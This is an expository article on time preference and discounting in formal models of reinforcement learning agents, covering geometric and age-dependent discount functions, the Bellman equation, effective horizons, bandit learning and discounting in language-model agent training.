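# Time Preference and Discounting in Formal Models of Reinforcement Learning Agents

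## Agents, environments and the problem of endless reward

Discounting means giving a reward less weight the later it arrives. Reinforcement learning is the branch of computer science concerned with agents that learn to act from a numerical reward, and most of its formal models include a discounting rule. The choice of rule affects how far ahead an agent plans, whether a best way of acting exists, and whether the agent will later stick to the plan it makes now.

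Economists studied time preference first, as a theory of how people trade present against future benefits, and computer scientists adopted much of their mathematics. Reinforcement learning adds the difficulty that an artificial agent may have no last step. It can then collect reward forever, and sums of infinitely many rewards are hard to compare.

### Histories, policies and values

In the standard model, an agent and an environment interact in steps. At each step the agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. The reward is a number, usually between 0 and 1. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) illustrates the model with a guessing game. In each round, someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses how many will land heads. A correct guess wins both coins, a reward of one dollar, and a wrong guess wins nothing.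 The player is the agent, the guess is the action, and the way the coins fall is the observation.

A history is the sequence of actions, observations and rewards up to a given time step. After two rounds, it might be "guessed 1, saw one head, won a dollar; guessed 1, saw two heads, won nothing." A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, after every history. "Always guess 1" is a policy that ignores the history. Another policy is to count the heads so far and switch to 0 or 2 if the coins begin to look biased. The environment is a rule that gives the probability of the next observation and reward after every history and action. If the coins are fair, a guess of 1 wins with probability 1/2, and a guess of 0 or 2 wins with probability 1/4.

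A policy and an environment together settle how much reward the agent can expect at each step. The value of the policy is the expected weighted sum of those rewards:

V = γ₁·E[r₁] + γ₂·E[r₂] + γ₃·E[r₃] + …

Here r₁ is the reward at step 1, E[r₁] is its expected size, and γ₁ is the weight the discounting rule gives step 1. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) observe in *Time Consistent Discounting* that multiplying all the weights by the same positive number leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, so only the ratios between the weights affect which policies are optimal.

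Much of the theory deals with a simpler class of environments. In a Markov decision process, or MDP, the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, so the agent can ignore earlier history. The game with fair coins is an MDP with a single state, since every round begins the same way. Rawat (2026) uses a two-state MDP in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*. Each period, a manager sees whether a bus engine has low or high mileage and decides whether to keep or replace it. Keeping a low-mileage engine earns 1, and half the time the engine has high mileage by the next period. Keeping a high-mileage engine earns only 0.2, and its mileage stays high. Replacing the engine costs 0.5 in either state, and the next period starts with low mileage.

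A decision about the engine affects later periods, unlike a guess about coins. A manager who looked only at the current period would never pay for a replacement, because keeping the engine earns 0.2 now and replacing it loses 0.5.

### Why adding up rewards fails

The obvious way to handle time is to give every reward a weight of 1 and add them up. This works for an agent with a known lifetime of m steps. A player who always guesses 1 can expect m/2 dollars, and one who always guesses 0 can expect m/4. But Hutter (2006) points out in *General Discounting versus Average Reward* that the lifetime is often unknown, if only because people may decide how long to run a system by watching how well it does. Letting m go to infinity avoids having to choose a lifetime.

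The players also can no longer be compared by their expected totals. Both totals are now infinite, so a player who earns twice as much per round, on average, ranks no higher than the other. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, use the convention that an infinite limit does not exist and that two infinite values cannot be compared.

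Comparing policies step by step settles their ranking in the guessing game, but does not always do so in the engine problem. If one manager never replaces the engine and another replaces it whenever mileage is high, and both start with a low-mileage engine, each expects a reward of 1 in the first period. In the second period, the manager who never replaces the engine is ahead, with 0.6 against 0.25. In the third, the other manager is ahead, with 0.625 against 0.4. Neither policy is ahead throughout, so ranking them requires a judgement about how to weigh early and late periods. One option is to compare average reward, which is the total divided by the number of steps, but this has its own difficulties.

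An agent can lack an optimal policy even when its total reward is always finite. In the waiting problem, an agent may collect a reward once, at a step k of its choosing, and receives 1 − 1/k. The reward is 0 at step 1, 0.5 at step 2, 0.9 at step 10 and 0.99 at step 100. Waiting from step k to step k + 1 adds 1/(k(k + 1)), which is tiny for large k but never zero, so collecting one step later is always better. Choosing the step at random does not help, because waiting one step longer than the chosen step would still give a larger reward. Policies can achieve values as close to 1 as one likes, but none reaches 1, so none is optimal.

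An agent that takes every profitable delay never collects, so it gets nothing. Hutter uses an environment of this kind to show what goes wrong as lifetimes grow. An agent with m steps to live does best by collecting at step m. As m increases, the agent collects later, and in the limit it waits forever. Hutter summarizes this as "Immortal agents are lazy". No total in the waiting problem ever exceeds 1, so an agent can fail in this way even when every sum is finite.

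### The two jobs of a discount

The usual solution is geometric discounting, which multiplies each reward by a constant γ, the discount factor, for every step of delay. γ is between 0 and 1. In an example from Legg and Hutter with γ = 0.95, a reward of 0.7 counts for about 0.42 at ten steps away and just over 0.004 at a hundred.

Legg and Hutter note that discounting has two separate effects: it keeps sums finite, and it weights rewards by time. Only the first effect is needed for the guessing game. The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 20 when γ is 0.95. Always guessing 1 then has a value of 10 and always guessing 0 has a value of 5, which restores the sensible ranking.

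Weighting rewards by time is a more substantive matter. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per step with another that spends 80 steps exploring, at an average of 0.2 per step, and then earns 1 per step. After 100 steps the quick agent leads by about 90 to 36. The explorer draws level at step 640, and by step 1,000 it leads by 936 to 900. Which agent is better depends on how much the later steps count, and making the sums finite does not settle that. The weights also set the effective horizon, roughly how many steps ahead still matter, and they penalize delay, which nothing did in the waiting problem.

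Favouring early rewards and keeping total reward finite are separate properties. The weights 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on favour early rewards, but they add up to infinity, so both coin players would still have infinite values. Legg and Hutter use no explicit weights and admit only environments in which total reward can never exceed 1, so sums are finite by assumption. This assumption alone does not guarantee that a best policy exists, because the waiting problem satisfies it and has no best policy.

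### Preference, risk or device

The weighted sum comes from the American economist Paul Samuelson, who introduced the discounted utility model in 1937. In that model, a person values a stream of future satisfactions by adding them up with weights that fall by a constant factor each period. According to Fiévet (2022), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, Samuelson's paper was mainly about measuring utility and dealt with decisions over time only indirectly.

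Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, quote a remark in Samuelson's original paper on "the arbitrariness of these assumptions". They argue that the constant discount factor was chosen for tractability and that neither rationality nor observed behaviour requires it. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, review regularities in human choice that contradict the model. They also find that the discount rates implied by people's choices vary enormously from study to study, so these studies do not supply a single value for γ.

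In economics, a discount factor usually represents a preference. Rawat describes it as a structural parameter, part of what the agent wants, whereas people in reinforcement learning often treat it as a setting for the user to tune. Miller and Yampolskiy show that an agent able to borrow and lend at an interest rate i will discount money by the factor 1/(1 + i), so a rate of 5% per period corresponds to a γ of about 0.952.

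The discount factor γ can also represent the risk that the interaction ends. Suppose that after each step it ends with probability 1 − γ, because someone switches the robot off or a part fails. Dewanto and Gallagher give the standard result that the expected undiscounted total reward up to that random end equals the discounted value over an infinite future. Discounting therefore does not require the agent to be impatient. They caution that a constant γ may misdescribe the risk if the chance of ending depends on the state or the agent's actions.

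The remaining possibility is that γ is only a computational device. Dewanto and Gallagher call this artificial discounting, where γ belongs to the solution method and the environment has no discount of its own. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains two practical benefits of setting γ below 1. It keeps returns finite when rewards are bounded, and it makes the Bellman operator a contraction. The Bellman operator recomputes the value of each state from the immediate reward and the discounted value of the next state. Because it is a contraction, each update brings any two sets of estimates closer together, so repeated updates converge on one answer.

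These readings can share a formula but differ on when γ is wrong. In the engine example, replacing a high-mileage engine is optimal when γ is above about 0.61, and below this level the manager should keep it for ever. If γ is 0.5 because the owner really does care half as much about each successive period, keeping the old engine is correct. It is also correct if the company has an even chance of scrapping the bus after every period, which one could check against the records. But if a programmer chose 0.5 to make an algorithm converge faster, and the owner cares about the long run, keeping the engine is a mistake, because the bus earns 0.2 per period indefinitely when timely replacement would bring in 0.5 on average. Dewanto and Gallagher show this trade-off in Q-learning, a common algorithm that estimates the value of actions from experience. Higher discount factors slowed its convergence,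 and lower ones led it to worse policies.

### When the agent does not know its environment

The discussion so far assumes known probabilities, which a learning agent does not have. AIXI, Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal learner, handles this uncertainty by considering every computable environment at once, in a mixture that favours simple ones. An environment μ starts with the weight 2 to the power −K(μ), where K(μ) is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a fixed universal computer. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, while a long irregular string generally has no such shortcut. Every extra bit of program length halves the weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe gets 1/1,024 and one that takes 20 bits gets about a millionth. In the guessing game, fair coins would start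 with more weight than coins with some elaborate bias, and the observed tosses would then shift weight towards the environments that had predicted them well. At each step AIXI takes the action with the greatest expected future reward under this mixture. No program can compute K exactly, as Legg and Hutter acknowledge, so nobody can build AIXI as defined, and researchers study it for what they can prove about it. The mixture determines what the agent should expect, but calculating "expected future reward" also requires a rule for valuing rewards at different times. Without such a rule, the waiting problem has no best policy even for an agent that knows its environment perfectly.

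## Discounting by a constant factor

Geometric discounting supplies such a rule with a single number, the discount factor γ. The value of a policy is then

V = E[r₁] + γ·E[r₂] + γ²·E[r₃] + …

The weights add up to 1/(1 − γ) because multiplying their sum S by γ removes only the first term, which is 1, so γS = S − 1. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this sum is the highest possible value. With γ = 0.99, no policy in any environment can have a value above 100. Hutter multiplies V by 1 − γ, which turns it into a weighted average of the rewards.

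### The Bellman equation

After the first reward, the rest of the sum has the same form as the whole, multiplied by γ. In an MDP, this links the value of each state to the values of the states that can follow it. Let V(s) be the best value attainable from state s, r(s, a) the expected reward for taking action a there, and P(s′|s, a) the probability that state s′ comes next. Then

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′|s, a) · V(s′) ]

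where the sum runs over all next states s′. This is the Bellman equation. For a high-mileage engine with γ = 0.9, it compares keeping the engine, worth 0.2 + 0.9·V(high), with replacing it, worth −0.5 + 0.9·V(low).

The unknown values appear on both sides, so the usual method is to start with a guess and repeatedly apply the Bellman update, which computes a new guess by putting the current one into the right-hand side. If the manager starts with 0 for both states, the first update gives 1 for low mileage and 0.2 for high. The second gives 1.54 and 0.4, and replacing a high-mileage engine is already better than keeping it (0.4 versus 0.38). Further updates approach 5.34 and 4.31.

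To see why this update is a contraction, take two guesses, V and W, and let d be the largest gap between them in any state. For a given action, the immediate reward is the same under both, so it cancels. The average value of the next state differs by at most d, because an average of gaps cannot exceed the largest gap. The update multiplies that average by γ, so the results differ by at most γd.

The update then takes the value of the best action, and this step cannot widen the gap. Suppose a is the best action under V. Under W, a is worth at most γd less, and the best action is worth at least as much as a. The maximum under W is therefore at most γd below the maximum under V, and the same reasoning works with V and W exchanged. So after one update, the largest gap is at most γd.

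The Bellman equation therefore has only one solution. If two solutions differed by d, an update would leave both unchanged, so the gap would remain d. But the update must also shrink the gap to at most γd, so d must be zero. A solution also exists. If the first update changes a guess by at most c, the second changes it by at most γc, the third by at most γ²c, and so on. These changes add up to at most c/(1 − γ), so the guesses converge to a limit, which is the solution.

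The agent acts optimally by taking an action that attains the maximum in each state. In a finite MDP, every state has such an action. A policy that also used the time step or the earlier history could not do better. If the values start at zero, n updates give the most that any policy can collect in n steps, and with rewards between 0 and 1, the rewards after step n add at most γⁿ/(1 − γ), which approaches zero as n grows. The time step is irrelevant because a constant factor gives the next ten rewards the same relative weights at step 1,000 as at step 1.

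Each update multiplies the error by at most γ, so convergence is slower when γ is close to 1. In the engine problem, 60 updates are enough to bring both values within 0.01 of their true values when γ is 0.9, but guaranteeing the same accuracy takes about 850 when γ is 0.99. These figures assume the manager knows the probabilities. Rawat notes that methods that learn from sampled transitions have only weaker, sublinear guarantees.

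### How far ahead the agent plans

Hutter defines the effective horizon as the smallest number of steps after which at most half of the remaining weight is left. Under geometric discounting, the share left after h steps is γ^h, which equals one half when h = ln 2 / ln(1/γ). Hutter calls the remaining weight divided by the weight of the current step the quasi-horizon. For a constant factor this is 1/(1 − γ), which is also the bound on total value. The first 1/(1 − γ) steps hold a little under two thirds of the weight for the factors below.

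| γ | Steps that hold half the weight | 1/(1 − γ) | Steps that hold 99% of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 14 | 20 | 90 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 100 | 459 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 1,000 | 4,603 |

A small change in γ can reverse a decision between two agents. Legg and Hutter's explorer, which earns little for 80 steps and more afterwards, has a higher value than their quick agent only if γ^80 is above 0.875, which requires γ to be above about 0.9983. A designer would therefore prefer the quick agent with γ = 0.99 and the explorer with γ = 0.999.

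A constant factor also gives the waiting problem a best policy. At step k, an agent can collect 1 − 1/k now or wait one step for 1 − 1/(k + 1), discounted by γ. Waiting is better when k² is less than 1/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.95 that limit is 20, so the agent waits at steps 1 to 4 and collects 0.8 at step 5. Discounted to step 1, this reward is worth 0.652, compared with 0.643 for collecting at step 4 and 0.645 for collecting at step 6. With γ = 0.999 the agent waits until step 32 and collects about 0.97. Any factor below 1 makes the agent collect eventually, but a factor closer to 1 makes it collect later.

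### When the horizon is too short

Hutter objects to a constant factor mainly because every effective horizon is too short for some task. A horizon of 5 steps is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. Raising γ helps with any particular task, but the designer has to choose γ before knowing which tasks the agent will meet.

The objection is more serious when the agent has to learn. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among several options, or arms, with unknown payoffs, and it learns about an arm only by pulling it. A Bayes-optimal agent starts with probabilities for how good each arm might be, updates them correctly after every pull, and maximizes expected discounted reward, but it can still settle permanently on a worse arm.

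The Gittins index shows how this happens. An arm's index is the sure payment per pull that the agent would value exactly as much as the chance to try the arm. With a constant discount factor and independent arms, the optimal policy is always to pull the arm with the highest index. *Gittens Index* (2019), a short online explainer, reproduces some values for γ = 0.75 from a 1979 paper by the statistician John Gittins, after whom the index is named.

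Suppose one arm pays 0.5 on every pull and the other pays 1 or nothing. The agent initially regards every probability of winning on the second arm as equally likely. In Gittins's table, this belief corresponds to a record of one win and one loss, with an index of 0.6211. That is more than 0.5, so the agent tries the uncertain arm. If it loses, the record becomes one win and two losses, the index drops to 0.4256, and the agent switches to the sure arm. The agent learns nothing about the uncertain arm by pulling the sure one, so the index stays there and the agent never goes back. If the uncertain arm really wins 90% of the time, there is a 10% chance that the agent abandons it after a single pull and earns 0.5 per step forever instead of an average of 0.9.

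Given the agent's weights, this is the right decision. After the loss, it expects 1/3 from another try, compared with a certain 1/2 otherwise. With γ = 0.75, the next three steps carry more than half of the total weight, so the agent has little time to benefit from a discovery. A higher γ would make it persist through more losses, but a long enough run of losses would still make it stop. *Choosing a Good Toolkit II* (Francetich and Kreps, 2023) describes it as well known that with independent arms and any discounting, an optimal decision maker has a positive probability of settling on a worse arm. *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation* (Brezzi and Lai, 2000) showed that discounting leads to incomplete learning in a more general model of such problems.

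Giving up on the arm, like keeping the old engine, is a mistake only if γ reflects neither the owner's preferences nor a real chance that the interaction ends. Hutter instead judges a learning agent by whether it eventually does as well as one that knew the environment from the start. No constant factor below 1 guarantees this in bandit problems.

### Planning with a lower factor

A designer can judge a policy with one value of γ, the evaluation factor, and have the algorithm search for that policy with another, the planning factor. When an agent has only a few observations of its environment, a planning factor lower than the evaluation factor can produce a policy that scores better under the evaluation factor. An agent that knew its environment exactly would gain nothing from planning with a different factor.

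An agent that learns from a small sample can overfit, treating accidents of the data as real patterns. One lucky transition can make a poor action look like the start of a high-reward path, and a long horizon lets such errors build up. A shorter horizon makes the agent less sensitive to these accidents but ignores some real long-term effects.

Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, made this connection exact for temporal-difference learning. After each observed transition, this method moves the estimate V(s) towards r + γV(s′), the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. If γₑ is the evaluation factor and γ is a lower planning factor, the size of the correction can be rewritten as

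r + γV(s′) − V(s) = (γ/γₑ) · [ (γₑ/γ)·r + γₑV(s′) − V(s) − ((γₑ − γ)/γ)·V(s) ]

The right-hand side is an update with the full factor γₑ, apart from some rescaling and the last term, which pulls V(s) towards zero. With γₑ = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, that term is a tenth of V(s). Lowering the factor therefore has the same effect as penalizing large value estimates, which is a standard way to limit overfitting (regularization).

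Amit and colleagues tested the idea on simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. They trained a learning algorithm called TD3 on at most 200,000 steps of experience with a range of discount factors, using 20 random seeds for each. They then scored every final policy by its average undiscounted total reward over 1,000 new episodes. With the full 200,000 steps, factors of around 0.99 did best. With less experience, lower factors were generally better, such as 0.8 (an effective horizon of about three steps) for a four-legged robot called Ant. The best setting varied considerably between robots, and Amit and colleagues recommend searching for it case by case.

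A later paper, *Rethinking Discount Regularization* (Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2024), found a flaw in the method. It studied agents that estimate the transition probabilities from data and then plan as if the estimates were correct. It proved that lowering the planning factor from γ to γₚ gives the same policy as keeping γ and assuming that, with probability (γ − γₚ)/γ, the next state does not depend on the current state or action. That possibility adds the same constant to the value of every action, so it does not affect which action is best, but the reduced weight on the estimated transitions does.

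Lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.9 is equivalent to adding one imaginary observation to the data for every ten real ones. An action observed 100 times gets ten imaginary observations, and an action observed ten times gets one, even though estimates based on the least data need the most correction. Rathnam and colleagues used 5,000 simulated data sets to compare the lower factor with a rule that added the same number of imaginary observations for every state and action. The fixed number gave clearly better policies in two of three environments and similar ones in the third. Their own method, which sets the correction separately for each state and action, matched or came close to the best results without any tuning. A version for agents that learn values directly, without estimating transitions, performed poorly.

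In *AdaGamma*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) use a small neural network to choose the discount factor γ for each state. The factor ranges from 0.900 to 0.999, which gives an effective horizon of about 7 to 693 steps. The contraction argument still holds, because each update shrinks the largest gap by at least the highest factor in use. Their proof covers a fixed assignment of factors in a finite MDP, but not the full system, in which the factors and value estimates change together.

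Such a network is awkward to train because γ is part of its training target. If the network only has to reduce the gap between V(s) and r + γV(s′), it can lower γ to rely less on V(s′), without learning which states need a long horizon. This happened in one test, where the factors clustered around 0.911 with a standard deviation across states of only 0.0014. AdaGamma instead compares the one-step estimate with rewards over several steps, discounted by a separate reference factor. In the same test, this gave an average factor of 0.971 and a standard deviation of 0.022.

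On a simulated humanoid, SAC, a standard algorithm, scored an average of 5,371 with γ fixed at 0.99 and 6,908 with AdaGamma. A simpler rule that adjusted a single factor for all states scored 6,606, so about four fifths of the gain did not require a different factor for each state. But Wang and colleagues found that fixing γ at the average their network had learned still gave lower scores than AdaGamma. They also ran a four-week trial with about a million users of JD Logistics, a Chinese delivery company, in which the algorithm chose which coupons to recommend. AdaGamma produced more orders per user than ordinary SAC, with almost identical spending on discounts.

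### Language-model agents

Agents built on large language models usually face tasks with a definite end. The model writes an answer or calls software tools over several turns, and the attempt stops when the model declares the task complete or reaches a limit, so total reward is finite without discounting (γ = 1). The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that nearly all training frameworks for language models set γ = 1 and that researchers rarely try other values. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) also describes γ = 1 as typical when the only reward comes at the end, and *EPO* (2025) uses it for agents that carry out household and science tasks in text-based simulations.

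This differs from common practice elsewhere in deep reinforcement learning. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that a factor below 1 generally makes training on complicated tasks much more stable, even when the goal involves no discounting. One exception in work on language-model agents is *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025), which discounts later rewards turn by turn so that the training signal reflects the order of the turns.

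Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCredit*, compared γ = 0.95 with γ = 1. They trained language models of three sizes on AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps in which a task might be to move one alarm and switch off the others. They credited each turn with the progress and final success that followed it. On 168 test tasks, averaged over three training runs, removing the discount raised the completion rate from 68.5% to 71.5% for the smallest model, from 68.2% to 78.2% for the middle one and from 65.1% to 78.7% for the largest. The smallest model's gain is not much larger than the variation between runs, but the other two gains are harder to attribute to chance.

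Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to what they call a length tax. With γ = 0.95, the first turn of a successful 20-turn attempt gets about 38% of the credit for the final success, and the first turn of a 40-turn attempt gets about 14%. When several attempts at a task succeed, training therefore favours the shortest. With discounting, the smallest model's attempts were 9% shorter, and the middle model's 20% shorter, than with a standard method that gives every turn equal credit. The losses were mostly on medium and hard tasks, where the models had learned to skip required steps.

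The same pressure towards shorter attempts can help when a shorter attempt is better. In *GEM*, Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to guess a number between 1 and 50, telling it after each guess whether the number was higher or lower. The best strategy is to halve the remaining range each time, which takes about 5.6 turns. Lower discount factors moved the model closer to that number of turns.

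## Discount functions that let the horizon grow with age

A constant discount factor gives an agent the same effective horizon at every age. Hutter proposes other sequences of weights, provided their sum is finite. If the weights fall by a smaller percentage at each step, an old agent looks further ahead than a young one.

### Weights that belong to dates

Let γₖ be the weight of step k, and let Γₖ be the remaining weight, γₖ + γₖ₊₁ + γₖ₊₂ and so on. The general definition of value dates from 2002, when Hutter, in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, defined the value of a policy at step k as the expected value of

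Vₖ = (γₖ·rₖ + γₖ₊₁·rₖ₊₁ + γₖ₊₂·rₖ₊₂ + …) / Γₖ

A reward's weight depends on the time step at which it arrives, counted from the agent's first step. The reward at step 100 has the weight γ₁₀₀ whether the agent is planning at step 1 or at step 99. The relative weights of two future rewards therefore never change, so these agents keep to their plans.

Raising the discount factor as the agent gets older would also lengthen the horizon, but it would change the agent's objective from one step to the next. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (2023) studies agents that apply one factor to the whole future at each step and may use a different factor at the next. If the factor rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the agent goes from valuing a reward at step 51 at 90% of an equal reward at step 50 to valuing it at 99%.

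Dividing by Γₖ, like multiplying by 1 − γ in the geometric case, makes the value a weighted average of future rewards without changing which policy is best. An agent that earns 0.9 at every step therefore has a value of 0.9 at every age. Without the division, as Hutter points out, future values would tend to zero in every environment and under every policy, because the remaining weight tends to zero.

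The Bellman equation keeps its form when discounting is not geometric, but its coefficients change with the agent's age. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, writes the value at step k as a weighted average of the current reward and the value at the next step. The coefficients are γₖ/Γₖ and Γₖ₊₁/Γₖ, where Γₖ is the total discount weight remaining from step k onward. Under geometric discounting, they are always 1 − γ and γ.

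### Five discount functions

Hutter compares five kinds of discount function. The last two columns below give the effective horizon at two ages.

| Discount function | Weight γₖ | Remaining weight Γₖ | Horizon at step 10 | Horizon at step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite lifetime, m = 2,000 | 1 up to step m, then 0 | m − k + 1 | 996 | 501 |
| Geometric, γ = 0.99 | γ^k | γ^k/(1 − γ) | 69 | 69 |
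| Quadratic | 1/(k(k + 1)) | 1/k | 10 | 1,000 |
| Power, ε = 0.5 | 1/k^(1 + ε) | about 1/(ε·k^ε) | about 30 | about 3,000 |
| Near-harmonic | 1/(k ln² k) | about 1/ln k | about 80 | about 1 million |

With a finite lifetime m, every step up to m counts equally and later steps don't count. The value is the average of the remaining rewards, and the horizon shrinks as the agent approaches m.

Quadratic and power discounting both give a horizon proportional to the agent's age. For power discounting, the horizon is about 2^(1/ε) − 1 times the age, so a smaller ε makes the agent more farsighted. With ε = 1, the horizon roughly equals the age, as in the quadratic case. With ε = 0.1, it is about a thousand times the age.

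Under near-harmonic discounting, the weights decrease almost as slowly as they can while still having a finite sum. The weights 1/k add up to infinity, but dividing them by ln² k makes the sum finite. The sequence starts at step 2 because ln 1 is zero. The horizon grows roughly as the square of age, so at step 1,000 the agent gives half of its weight to rewards more than about a million steps away.

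Leike adds the discount function e^(−√k)/√k, which falls more slowly than a geometric function but faster than any power function. Its horizon grows with the square root of the agent's age, from about 5 steps at step 10 to about 45 at step 1,000.

### Quadratic discounting at two ages

The quadratic weights are easy to add up because each is a difference of two fractions:

1/(k(k + 1)) = 1/k − 1/(k + 1)

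In the sum from step k onward, the −1/(k + 1) in the first term cancels the +1/(k + 1) in the next, and later terms cancel in the same way, leaving Γₖ = 1/k. After h more steps, the remaining weight is 1/(k + h), which is k/(k + h) of the weight at step k. This fraction is one half when h = k, so the effective horizon at age k is exactly k.

A reward ten steps away counts for 26% of an immediate one at step 10 and 98% at step 1,000. At step k, the current reward has 1/(k + 1) of the remaining weight, and all later rewards together have the other k/(k + 1). A reward of 1 now is therefore worth as much as a reward of 1/k at every later step. The agent would give up a reward of 1 for anything more than 0.1 at every later step if it were at step 10, or anything more than 0.001 if it were at step 1,000.

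The waiting problem, in which collecting on the jth step pays 1 − 1/j, shows the same change. If the problem begins when the agent is at step 10, the agent collects on the problem's third step and gets 0.67. If it begins when the agent is at step 1,000, the agent waits until the problem's 23rd step and gets 0.96.

Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation*, looked for this effect in a simulation. Their agent, which knew its environment, could take a reward of 4 at almost any time, or choose another action six times in a row and receive 1,000 on the sixth. With the weights 1/k^1.01, it took the small reward for about 100 steps, then alternated between the two, and pursued only the large reward by the end of the 200 steps. It earned 15,412, compared with 33,000 for always pursuing the large reward and 792 for always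 taking the small one. Lamont and colleagues attribute the change to the growing horizon.

The weights do not support that explanation. At step 1, a reward of 1,000 on the sixth step is worth about 164 immediate units, while six rewards of 4 are worth less than 10 in total, so an exact planner would have pursued the large reward from the start. The simulated agent planned by sampling possible futures, with a fixed bonus for trying neglected actions, and Lamont and colleagues had set this bonus very low. They also did not divide values by Γₖ, so the values shrank as the agent aged while the bonus stayed the same. The bonus may have been too small to affect the agent's choices early on but large enough later, which would produce the same behaviour.

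### Why an optimal policy exists

Lattimore and Hutter prove that an optimal policy exists in every environment if the discount function is summable, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and there are finitely many actions and percepts (observations paired with rewards). The proof combines a bound on the importance of distant rewards with the fact that an agent has only finitely many ways to act in any fixed number of steps.

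Suppose two policies choose the same actions after every history during the first n steps, so their expected rewards in those steps are equal. The later rewards contribute between 0 and Γₙ₊₁ to the weighted sum, so the values of the two policies at step 1 differ by at most Γₙ₊₁/Γ₁. This bound is the same for all such pairs of policies, and it approaches zero as n grows because the weights have a finite sum. Value is therefore continuous, in the sense that policies that agree for long enough have nearly equal values.

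With two actions and two percepts, there are 21 possible histories at which the agent might make one of its first three decisions. That allows 2²¹, or about two million, ways to act over three steps. The number grows very quickly with more steps but is always finite.

Consider a sequence of policies whose values approach V\*, the least upper bound on what any policy can achieve. Since there are only finitely many actions, infinitely many of these policies share the same first action, and we keep only those. Infinitely many of the remaining policies make the same choices at step 2 after every possible history, so we again keep only those, and we repeat this for every later step. We define π as the policy that makes the shared choice at each step.

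For any n, π agrees for n steps with infinitely many policies in the original sequence, including some with values arbitrarily close to V\*. By the bound above, the value of π is at least V\* − Γₙ₊₁/Γ₁. This holds for every n, so the value of π is V\*, and π is optimal. The selection argument works because the set of policies is compact, meaning that every sequence of policies has a subsequence that converges to a policy in the set. A randomized policy cannot do better, since its value is an average of the values of deterministic policies.

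The undiscounted waiting problem has the same compact set of policies, but value is not a continuous function of the policy. The policies "collect at step 10", "collect at step 100", "collect at step 1,000" and so on approach the policy "never collect". Their values rise towards 1, but the value of never collecting is 0. With summable weights, the value of collecting at step k is at most γₖ/Γ₁, which falls to 0 as k grows, so the discontinuity disappears.

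The other conditions matter too. If an agent could choose any whole number n and receive a reward of 1 − 1/n, it would have no best choice even for a single step. If rewards could grow without limit, the weighted sum might be infinite, as it is under quadratic discounting when the reward at each step k is k.

The proof does not provide a practical way to find the policy. One approach is to plan up to some date and ignore everything later. Leike shows that this changes the value of any policy by at most the share of weight beyond that date. To keep this error below 0.01, an agent with γ = 0.99 has to look about 460 steps ahead at any age. A quadratic agent has to look about 990 steps ahead at step 10 and 99,000 at step 1,000.

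### The clock becomes part of the state

The best action in an MDP depends only on the state when the discount factor is constant, but with other discount functions it generally depends on the time as well. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) finds the same in a continuous-time model, whose value function and optimal policy both depend on time.

In the engine problem with a constant discount factor, replacing a high-mileage engine is worthwhile if the factor is above about 0.61. Under quadratic discounting, the weight of the next period relative to the current one is k/(k + 2), which is 0.6 at step 3 and 0.67 at step 4. Working backwards through the Bellman equation shows that the manager should keep a high-mileage engine at steps 1 to 3 and replace it from step 4 onward, even though the engine, costs and probabilities stay the same.

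A policy for this manager has to take both the mileage and the date as inputs, so two states become infinitely many state-date pairs. Chen and Allen (2025), in *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning*, use a separate decision rule for each time step. They note that earlier work on tasks with a fixed end replaced the state with a time-state pair. This makes learning harder for an agent with a single endless life, because each date comes only once and the agent can never return to the same pair.

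Chen and Allen prove that versions of value iteration and Q-learning converge when discount factors vary over time, even if some factors exceed 1. But they assume that the remaining weight divided by the current weight always stays below a fixed limit. For quadratic discounting this ratio is k + 1, which grows without limit as the agent ages, so their proofs do not cover it. The contraction argument for a constant factor fails for a related reason. The one-step factor k/(k + 2) approaches 1 as the agent ages, so there is no fixed factor below 1 by which every update is guaranteed to shrink the error.

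The designer also has to decide when the clock starts. Two copies of a program with the same state and knowledge will act differently if one is at step 2 and the other at step 1,000. If engineers restart an agent at step 1,000, its horizon falls from 1,000 steps to one only if they also reset its clock. Under geometric discounting the starting date doesn't matter, because moving it multiplies all future weights by the same number.

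### Whether a growing horizon avoids an arbitrary choice

Hutter recommends quadratic discounting mainly because, unlike a constant factor, it does not require the designer to choose a global time scale in advance. A quadratic agent's horizon eventually exceeds any fixed length. Hutter adds that people aged k usually plan no more than about k years ahead.

The comparison with people is only rough. Lattimore and Hutter, in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, also hold that age-dependent discount functions describe humans best. But an 80-year-old has little reason to plan 80 years ahead, and the finite-lifetime row of the table, where the horizon shrinks with age, would fit late life better. The human case gives some support for a horizon that depends on age, but much less for one that grows forever.

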